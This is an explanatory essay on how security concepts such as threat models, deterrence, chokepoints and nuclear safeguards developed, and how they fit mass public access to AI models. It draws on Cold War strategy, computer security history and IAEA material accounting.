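# How security thinking changes when powerful technology reaches the general public

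## Background: threats, adversaries and dual-use technology

Between August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and October 1952, when Britain tested its own, two governments held every nuclear weapon in the world. In September 2026, 1.2 billion people a week were using OpenAI's products, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The best known is ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language. A chatbot cannot destroy a city as a nuclear weapon can, but the number of people who hold a technology matters for security as well as its power. American planners in 1950 knew which other government had the bomb and could spend years studying it. Nobody can study 1.2 billion people in that way, and very few of them mean any harm.

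Governments, police forces and companies use security thinking to decide what to protect, against whom, and how. Much of it dates from a time when a few states and organisations held the most dangerous technologies, and it works best against a small number of known opponents. Some writers asked early on how well it would work once the public held such technologies too. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring new kinds of accident and abuse "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, who write on law and security, wrote of "technologies of mass empowerment" and asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere".

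### Threats and adversaries

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, and what they assume the attacker can do. People often make threat models without calling them that. A householder who locks the front door but has plain glass in the ground-floor windows is protecting the contents of the house from a passing thief, and assumes the thief will try the door handle but won't smash a window in view of the street. Different threats require different precautions. The householder would need an alarm to guard against a professional burglar with tools, and sandbags if there were a river at the end of the garden.

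An adversary is a person, group or state that deliberately seeks to cause the harm in question. A burglar is an adversary, but a guest who accidentally leaves the bath running and brings down the ceiling is not, even if the repair costs more than a burglary would have.

Analysts traditionally divide the threat from an adversary into capability, which is what the actor can do, and intent, which is what it wants to do. A locksmith can enter almost any house on the street but doesn't want to, while a recently evicted tenant may want to get in but no longer has a key. A person poses little threat without both capability and intent, so a defender can work on either one, for example by changing the locks or settling the dispute.

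Some recent definitions of threat modelling are broader. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes it as a search for an AI system's weaknesses and for ways that people could exploit or misuse the system, or that it could "otherwise cause harm". This includes harm that no adversary intends. A threat model that begins by naming an attacker has no obvious place for such harm, and the omission matters more as the number of users grows.

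A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, so restricting one kind of use also restricts the other. For example, a shop can't sell a kitchen knife that cuts food but can't injure people. Software can also be dual-use. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems that write working code can also help to write malware, which is software that damages computers or breaks into them.

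Almost everything is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone is little help in deciding what to restrict. Banning kitchen knives would burden every household to prevent a small number of stabbings, some of which would happen anyway with another weapon, while keeping weapons-grade uranium off the open market inconveniences hardly anyone. How much a restriction burdens people depends mostly on how many of them want the harmless use and whether a substitute would serve them as well.

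### How a capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to additional holders, whom observers usually count one by one. Similarly, someone who gives copies of a house key to a cleaner, a neighbour and a cousin can still list the holders, and can ask for a key back if one of them proves unreliable. Diffusion is the spread of a capability through a whole population as it becomes cheaper and more widely available. Mobile phone cameras spread this way, and no authority keeps a list of who carries one.

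The two words suggest different kinds of measurement and response. When a state acquires nuclear weapons, that is a distinct event, and other governments can negotiate with the state, impose sanctions on it or prepare to fight it. Phone ownership is measured as a percentage, which each new owner raises only slightly.

Mass access means that ordinary members of the public can obtain and use a powerful technology. Cars are a familiar example. They are heavy and fast enough to kill, and in most countries nearly any adult who passes a test may drive one. Mass access is compatible with rules. Drivers are subject to licensing, speed limits and compulsory insurance, but the authorities who write those rules assume that most adults will drive.

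A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine, skill or supplier that everyone needs in order to gain a capability. The pharmacy counter is a chokepoint for prescription medicine because the pharmacist can refuse a sale, record it or phone the doctor. Joy identified two chokepoints for nuclear weapons, at least in their early decades: raw materials so rare that they were "effectively unavailable", and closely protected information. Joy worried that newer technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them.

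That forecast was sweeping, and a technology can keep a chokepoint at one stage after losing it at another, as AI has. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can build one, but using one takes only a phone and an internet connection.

### AI models and who can use them

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of software. Engineers train the program by showing it a very large number of examples while a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. They do not write out the rules it follows. The most important parameters are the weights, which set how strongly one part of the model influences another. Training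 is the expensive part. Once it is over, the model's abilities are stored in a file of these numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The term is relative, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be unremarkable the next, although it can still do everything it could do before.

Many companies keep the weights of their best models private. The model runs on computers the company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The company can log requests, refuse them, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, or withdraw the model.

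An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that the maker cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. They also describe large benefits for research and commerce, above all for people and organisations with few resources. Open-weight models are dual-use in the strict sense, since university laboratories and criminals alike can adapt them to their own purposes. Running the largest ones still takes expensive hardware, though users can rent it.

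"Frontier" refers to a model's capability and "open-weight" to control over it, and a model can be either, both or neither.

Generative AI products create text, images or other content. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's population aged 15 to 64 used one in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point in three months, according to a September 2026 Thai-language report on the news site RYT9. The figure was 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 per cent in Thailand, and it was probably lower still in many other countries.

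The estimate is rough. Microsoft derives it from its own usage data and corrects for market share, internet access and population, according to *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). A person who tried a chatbot once in the quarter counts the same as one who uses it all day. Slightly more than five billion people are in that age range, so the share comes to about a billion users. OpenAI's own count for September is higher, even though it covers one company and includes only weekly users. However, that count is later, has no age limits and may include some people twice.

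Price keeps few people from using ChatGPT. A Chinese news item of December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, reports that it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom somewhat more than 100 million pay. Roughly eleven in twelve therefore use it for free.

### Three sources of harm

A widely used technology can do harm through deliberate attack, through accident or carelessness, and through the combined effect of many small acts. Cars do harm in all three ways. A driver can steer into a crowd on purpose, or glance at a phone and hit a cyclist. The exhaust from several hundred thousand cars in a city also shortens people's lives, even when every driver is careful.

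The analysis of capability and intent fits only the driver who attacks the crowd. The distracted driver had no intent to discover, so a background check the day before would have found nothing of interest. The exhaust fumes involve no culpable act, because each journey adds too little pollution to measure. Joy gives a similar example from medicine, where the overuse of antibiotics has led to resistant and much more dangerous bacteria, a result no patient or doctor wanted.

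Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society, such as job losses and the weakening of people's judgement when they rely too heavily on AI.

A malfunction is a failure of the system itself, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or writing faulty code, whereas a careless user can do damage with a tool that is working perfectly. Malfunction and carelessness often combine, as when a chatbot gives a wrong dose and a tired nurse does not check it.

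Real cases can also combine accident and attack. An employee who reuses an old password is careless, but the harm comes only when a thief tries it. Having more careless users therefore gives an adversary more openings.

### What a security institution can do

A security institution may be an army, a police force, a regulator or the security team of a company. It has five main kinds of response:

- It can deter, by threatening a punishment or retaliation severe enough that an adversary decides against the attack.
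- It can deny the means, by keeping the necessary material, machine or knowledge out of reach.
- It can screen users, by checking who is asking for a technology before they get it and sometimes by watching what they do with it afterwards.
- It can protect the target, by making an attack more likely to fail or less damaging if it succeeds.
- It can help society to recover, by treating the injured, restoring services and repairing what the harm has broken.

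These responses do not all address the same sources of harm. Deterrence works only on adversaries who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. The threat of a fine for negligence makes some people more careful, but it cannot deter a mistake that someone does not know they are making. Screening is good at catching people with a record or an implausible story, but an honest, clumsy customer will normally pass.

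Denying people access to a material works whatever their motive, because someone without the material can't misuse or spill it. But it also deprives honest users of the technology, and they are nearly everyone when a dual-use technology is widely available.

Protection and recovery depend least on knowing who caused the harm. A hospital with spare beds and its own generator is better off after a bombing, an industrial accident or a storm. Protection and recovery both contribute to resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Bengio and colleagues argue for resilience because they think other measures against AI risks will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

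These approaches also burden different people. Deterrence and screening cost the state or the seller money and reduce some innocent people's privacy. Denial keeps the technology from everyone who wanted it for a harmless use. Protection is usually left to whoever owns the target, and a small clinic or a village water company may be much less able to pay for it than a bank.

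## How security planning came to centre on the deliberate adversary

In the decades after the Second World War, military strategists, nuclear regulators and computer scientists all came to centre their planning on a person or government that means to do harm. The change came late in computing: until about 1970, designers of commercial machines expected accidents, and they began to plan for hostile users only when owners could no longer vouch for everyone at a terminal.

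### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer reduced the perception of a threat to the product of two estimates:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Defence analysts still repeat a shortened version of Singer's formula, that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces it to Singer's article on Cold War disarmament. Singer multiplied the estimates of capability and intent because a threat needs both, so if either is zero, the product is zero.

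Singer hoped to reduce capability by having governments hand their weapons to the United Nations, but they never did. Greenhough points out that it was intent that eventually fell, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Thousands of Soviet warheads still existed after the collapse.

The shortened version leaves out the words "perception" and "estimated", which matter because both quantities are one side's guesses about the other. Capability is usually easier to guess, since missile silos show up in photographs. Intent is much harder, even with a single opponent. In the 1930s, British leaders had an embassy in Germany's capital and a book by its ruler, but they still failed to understand the scope of Nazi Germany's aims. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge each other's intentions, notes that the twentieth century might have looked very different if they had understood it.

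Greenhough compares Singer's formula with one from risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. They look alike, but the risk formula also covers floods and accidents, which have no intent behind them to estimate.

### Deterrence

A government that can't take away a rival's weapons can still try to change what the rival chooses to do with them. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), treating deterrence as a form of bargaining between opponents who can hurt each other.

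Deterrence works by changing an attacker's calculation. An attacker expects to gain G from an attack, and believes that retaliation will follow with probability p and do damage C. The attack is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × C, so the defender tries to raise p or C. Both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines largely to keep p high, because a surprise attack was very unlikely to destroy them all. Schelling also stressed that a threat must come with a promise not to punish a rival that holds back, because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

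G, p and C are all the attacker's beliefs, which the defender can only influence. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is to be carried out. A defender may be well able to retaliate and still fail to deter an opponent who thinks the threat is a bluff. A defender can also deter an opponent partly by luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, and Jervis thinks this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

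### The design basis threat

The owner of a nuclear power station can't threaten retaliation, so it has to stop an attack at the site. No guard force could stop an army, so the owner needs to know how strong an attack to prepare for. Engineers had a similar problem with natural hazards, and solved it by designing each reactor to withstand an earthquake or flood of a specified size. Regulators likewise specified the human attack that a plant must be able to withstand.

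The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, uses the term "design basis threat" for a general description of the adversaries against whom a plant must defend "with high assurance". Its regulations have included one since 1979. One version covers sabotage, and another covers the theft of material that could go into a weapon. Companies use them to plan barriers, train guards and write emergency plans. The public rule gives only an outline. Details such as the attackers' weapons are in classified or restricted documents, which draw largely on intelligence.

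For a long time, the attacker that US nuclear plants were required to plan for was weak. Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman complained in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* (2003) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never required plants to guard against more than three attackers helped by one insider. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the 1990s requirements also assumed a "passive" insider, who could pass on information about the plant but would take no part in the assault.

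After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its specification of the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. It did this first by orders to the plants in April 2003 and then in a general rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The specified attackers could now come in several coordinated groups, enter at several points, bring a vehicle bomb by land or water, and attack through computers. They were also willing "to kill or be killed", so the threat of punishment would do little to deter them.

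Public commenters on the draft asked why the attacking force it specified was still smaller than the 19 hijackers of 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings. The FBI had instead counted a single act by four teams. The commission weighed both views in a statistical analysis of how large a force to specify. Past attacks alone can't settle such a number, because analysts first have to decide what counts as one attack.

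The specification also depends on who is responsible for defence. The commission described it as the "composite set of adversary features" that private guards should reasonably have to defeat, which leaves anything stronger to the state. A campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for steel shields around reactors to stop a jumbo jet. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the commission considered better airport and airline security the best protection against such an attack, and its final rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air.

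The argument over cost has come back. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to replace its detailed requirements with a "performance-based" framework directed at "credible risks", according to its *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replied that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences and that the aim was to save the owners money. Generous protection is affordable only because there are so few sites. The United States has fewer than a hundred working power reactors, so each site can have its own armed guards.

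### The malicious user

Military cryptographers had been making assumptions about their enemies since the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a good cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*). Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

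Early computers needed less security planning because their owners could lock them in a guarded room. This stopped working in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from distant terminals. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), Willis Ware asked whether a foreign intelligence service might find it worth the effort to target a computer network. He then chaired the task force that produced *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board report for the Pentagon.

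The task force sorted the dangers into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack, and left physical attack outside its scope. Its examples of penetration included wiretaps, guessing a four-digit access code, and "trap-doors", which are hidden ways past a system's controls. It concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. The Defense Science Board advised against putting secrets in an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

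Two years later the US Air Force wanted open systems anyway, because clearing every user to the highest level or running separate machines was expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for a panel of experts, traced the idea of a "malicious user" to this demand. When every user had top clearance, planners had considered the threat from inside removed "by definition". Once users had different clearances, planners had to assume that someone at a terminal might try to take over the machine.

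The designers of existing machines had assumed that any apparent violation was an accident, and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. The panel noted that teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson thought this kind of test was unsatisfactory, because a team that failed to break in would prove only that it had found no flaw. The panel wanted manufacturers to design security in from the start, and thought this might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 per cent.

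Computer security planning began to focus on deliberate adversaries because more people were gaining access to computers. The Air Force had very few computer users by today's standards, but they were already too mixed a group for anyone to vouch for all of them. The panel also considered accidents, but thought that well-understood techniques could largely deal with them.

### An attacker without a name

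By the early 1980s computer scientists could describe an attacker precisely without saying who the attacker was. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied the rules two computers follow to exchange secret messages. They assumed that the encryption was unbreakable and that a "saboteur" could obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any other user as a legitimate member, and be the receiver in a conversation that any user starts.

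In one example Alice wants to send Bob a secret, M. She sends (A, E_B(M), B), which is her name, the secret encrypted so that only Bob can read it, and his name. Bob's computer confirms receipt by returning the secret encrypted for Alice, as (B, E_A(M), A). A saboteur called Z can read M in four steps:

1. Z intercepts Alice's message on its way to Bob.
2. Z swaps Alice's name for Z's own and sends Bob (Z, E_B(M), B).
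3. Bob's computer follows the rules and confirms receipt to the apparent sender, with (B, E_Z(M), Z).
4. Z decrypts E_Z(M) in the ordinary way and has the secret.

Alice can prevent this by encrypting her name together with M, so that a false name outside won't match the one inside. Surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption makes the repaired version breakable again. Dolev and Yao gave procedures for deciding whether such a set of rules is secure, because informal arguments so often went wrong.

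In Singer's terms, Dolev and Yao assumed maximum intent and studied only capability. Nobody has to judge whether a particular user is hostile, because the rules must hold even if one is. This is a great advantage on a public network, but it depends on having a mathematical defence, which few physical targets have. The guarantee also covers only the secrecy of a message, and Dolev and Yao acknowledged that other kinds of sabotage could defeat the purpose of the rules.

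Companies later turned this way of thinking into checklists. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's engineers a list of six threats with the acronym STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be another user
- tampering with data
- repudiability, which lets a user deny having done something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, which makes a system unavailable
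- elevation of privilege, by which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers

Earlier papers by experts had typically listed the possible attackers and the assets at stake. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack says that a paper on smart cards he wrote with Bruce Schneier, at about the same time as STRIDE, did this. With STRIDE, an engineer goes through a product's design and asks what could go wrong. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a later version that people without security training could use.

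Kohnfelder and Garg brought accidents back into the definition of a threat, which they described as any potential harmful occurrence, "malicious or otherwise". One of their examples is a user who deletes sensitive files by mistake, but most still involve an intruder.

### The conditions for deterrence

The three professions followed much the same procedure. They listed the possible attackers, estimated what each could do and wanted to do, and looked for a way to deter, block or catch them. Each adapted the list to its own problem. Cold War strategists had one main adversary, the nuclear regulators combined many possible attackers into one composite force, and Dolev and Yao assumed a single saboteur with every power their model allowed.

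Blocking can work against an attacker nobody has identified, but deterrence works best when there are few possible attackers, the defender can identify whoever attacked, and the attackers have something to lose and can receive and believe a warning.

| Condition | Two superpowers | A terrorist cell | A million anonymous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, one main opponent each | Few members, but perhaps many unknown cells | No |
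| Identifiable | Usually, from the launch site of a missile | Often, but sometimes only after the attack | Only through a separate investigation of each case |
| Something to lose | Cities, armies and the government itself | Little, if the members expect to die | A great deal for most, very little for some |
| Able to receive a warning | Yes, through diplomats and later a direct line | Partly, through public statements and sponsors | Most can read a general notice, but nobody can warn them individually |

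The superpowers met all four conditions, but the result was still not very reassuring. Stigler (2016) recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at "between one in three and even". Some estimates at the time put the deaths from a nuclear exchange above 200 million. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, but even a one-in-twenty chance of war is a risk nobody would want to take often.

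A terrorist cell is harder to deter, but it can sometimes be done. Its members may welcome death, but the people who finance, shelter or supply them often have homes, businesses or a government to lose, so a defender can threaten those people instead. Good defences can also discourage a cell whose members fear failure more than death.

The million anonymous users are an awkward case for deterrence. Unlike the terrorists, most of them have something to lose, such as a job, a family or a reputation, and would be horrified by a visit from the police. But most of them would never have attacked anyone anyway. The threat of punishment has to deter the few who might, and the defender knows almost nothing about them.

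### Criminal law as a test

Criminal law seems to show that deterrence doesn't need a short list of opponents. The police don't know who is thinking of burgling a house tonight, but everyone faces the same punishment for burglary, the police catch some of the burglars, and the threat deters some people the police have never met.

There is good evidence that the chance of being identified deters crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police force, and an improvised watch corps took over. According to the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes, robbery and theft in Copenhagen rose steeply, while fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, rose far less. The difference suggests that much of the deterrence had come from the chance of being identified, although wartime shortages may explain part of the rise in theft.

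Criminal law does not prevent every burglary, and nobody expects it to. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would each commit a burglary this year if there were no law, and fear of prison deters 95 per cent of them. Fifty burglaries still happen, but insurers pay for the losses and most governments would be very pleased with the result. If 20 people would otherwise release a deadly virus and the law deters the same proportion, one person still releases it, which may cause a catastrophe.

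Police also get more than one chance to catch a burglar, because a thief who escapes after the first job will probably try again, and they can learn from each attempt. An attacker who needs to succeed only once gives them no such opportunity, and punishment can't undo the deaths the attack causes.

Governments have tried to get round this by making it a crime to plan or prepare an attack, so that police can act before anyone dies. Police do stop plots this way, but they have to find the plotters first, and the threat of a longer sentence does little to help them do that.

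Deterrence can therefore work on a whole population when society can tolerate the cases it fails to prevent. This is true of burglary and even of murder, which no country has eliminated. Deterrence is not enough for harms so large that society cannot tolerate a single case.

### Insiders

Security specialists had doubts about their method long before the public gained access to powerful technology. One doubt concerned insiders, whom planners list as trusted people rather than attackers. An employee already has access and knowledge, so planners only have to estimate intent, which is the harder part of Singer's formula.

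The Defense Science Board warned in 1970 that an agent within an organisation could do damage that looked accidental. At American nuclear plants, the 2003 orders brought more thorough screening of staff, and in 2005 Congress told the commission to consider attacks in which several employees helped, instead of one. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that once an administrator turned rogue, Microsoft could do "very little" to protect the system. They added that the cause of such trouble was more often innocent, such as an administrator browsing the web from an account with too many privileges.

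Nuclear regulators' fitness-for-duty programmes apply to staff whether or not they are hostile. They include drug and alcohol tests, which can identify a loyal employee who is unfit to work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would revise these tests as well as the defences against attack.

### Planning without a named enemy

A second doubt was whether planners could predict who the next enemy would be. Through the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the usual examples. Its Quadrennial Defense Review of 30 September 2001 adopted what it called a capabilities-based approach, in which planners would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would happen. Officials had written most of the review before the attacks of 11 September,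 which became an example of an enemy whose methods mattered more than its identity.

A planner lists methods of attack, such as a missile strike, a car bomb or an intrusion into a computer network, and assesses how well existing forces would cope with each. The same defence may then work against several enemies, including ones that don't yet exist. But the list has no obvious end, because planners can always imagine another weapon for a hypothetical enemy, whereas a named enemy has a limited budget and arsenal. For this reason Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, who did much to develop the method, insisted that planners work within a budget and choose between capabilities.

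The nuclear rule of 2007 similarly specifies what attackers can do without naming them. Intelligence about real groups still influences the specification, so the shift was one of degree. Capabilities-based planning suits a world with many possible attackers better than a list of enemies does. But it still lists only ways to attack, so it leaves out careless users.

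## Denying access to the means: nuclear material and encryption compared

A government that keeps the ingredients of a weapon out of reach doesn't have to guess who would misuse them. This approach has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have them. It worked badly for strong encryption, which the US government tried to keep from foreigners until about 2000, when it largely gave up.

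### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the useful form, uranium-235, and raising that share takes a plant full of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

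In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to learn how much of the difficulty of building one lay in the design. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a weapon using only published literature, and a third joined them in 1965. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth" country that might get the bomb next. The three could consult the laboratory's experts only in writing, so that the experts' facial expressions could not give anything away. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years.

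The physicists chose the harder of two basic designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Frank, an experienced weapons designer, later told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The plutonium would have been much harder to obtain. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kilograms of it would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

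The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design was a weak barrier even in the 1960s, but it does not show that anyone could build a bomb. The three physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the field, and Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded. Nobody built the device, and Frank thought practical understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

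In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without the material barrier, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to suppress the idea by closing physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. It could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they are in every house. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

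### How inspectors account for it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. These checks, called safeguards, covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

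At a plant, safeguards work much like stocktaking in a warehouse:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and divides each plant into areas where staff can measure whatever enters or leaves.
2. The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, which gives a running total called the book inventory.
3. From time to time the operator measures everything actually present, which gives the physical inventory.
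4. Inspectors compare the records with each other, then count, weigh and sample the material for themselves.
5. They investigate any difference between the two inventories that measurement error can't explain.

The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the standard equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg. If staff then find 104.6 kg, the MUF is 0.4 kg.

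Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies. It is seldom zero for powders and liquids, which have to be measured, because no measurement is exact.

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would have to enrich the material further.

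How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a thief or a government could turn nuclear material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that all the necessary workshops exist and the other parts of the weapon are ready.

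Accounting is least reliable at large plants. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an annual balance could easily miss the loss of enough for a weapon. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

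The thresholds are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a weapon, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and says this makes any change politically contentious.

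For years inspectors concentrated on the material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at sites next to ones they had been visiting. The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors now try to verify that each declaration is complete as well as correct.

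For each state under full safeguards, the agency's analysts also work out every plausible technical route to one significant quantity of nuclear material. They do not judge whether the government intends to take any of these routes, so the agency avoids making an accusation it could rarely prove.

### Supplier controls and the Khan network

Inspections can't stop a government from building a secret plant, but suppliers can refuse to sell it the equipment. In the early 1970s, a committee of treaty members drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear material and specialised equipment that a member should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the material. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines now also cover dual-use items, such as machine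 tools that could make parts for either centrifuges or pumps.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way round these controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that did research for a European enrichment firm, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying parts from European companies, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network bought parts one at a time, often from firms that didn't know what the parts were for, and sent them through Dubai under false descriptions. When a part was too hard to buy, the network hired an ordinary workshop to make it. One factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components.

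In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying some of those components to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The network had got past export controls and sold it centrifuges and even drawings for a warhead, but Libya had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Iran's engineers, who had more time and a stronger industrial base, did learn to run the centrifuges.

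### From Kennedy's fear to today's count

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25" nations had nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear powers in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they have about 12,187 warheads.

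Denying access to material only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he described what might happen "unless we are successful", so his statement was closer to a warning than a forecast. West Germany and Japan could have built weapons but relied on American protection instead. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. In these cases the government's intentions mattered more than its access to material.

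Denying access to nuclear material probably does more to explain why terrorist groups lack nuclear weapons than why most states do, since terrorist groups have no ally to protect them and no treaty to honour. Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear material in the 1990s and failed. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

A count of nine also leaves out countries that have come close to building a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) argues that this threshold is increasingly important for policy. Iran, for example, had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in June 2025, according to a European Union statement to the IAEA's board. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

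Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors had not returned to them by November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran has also refused to let inspectors into another plant, at Isfahan, that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In October, Iran's government had yet to decide whether to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

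The IAEA's planning estimate is that highly enriched uranium can be turned into weapon components within weeks, and inspectors had been away from Iran's bombed sites for seventeen months. The estimate assumes working facilities. The bombing may have left Iran without them, but the agency still can't say where all the material is.

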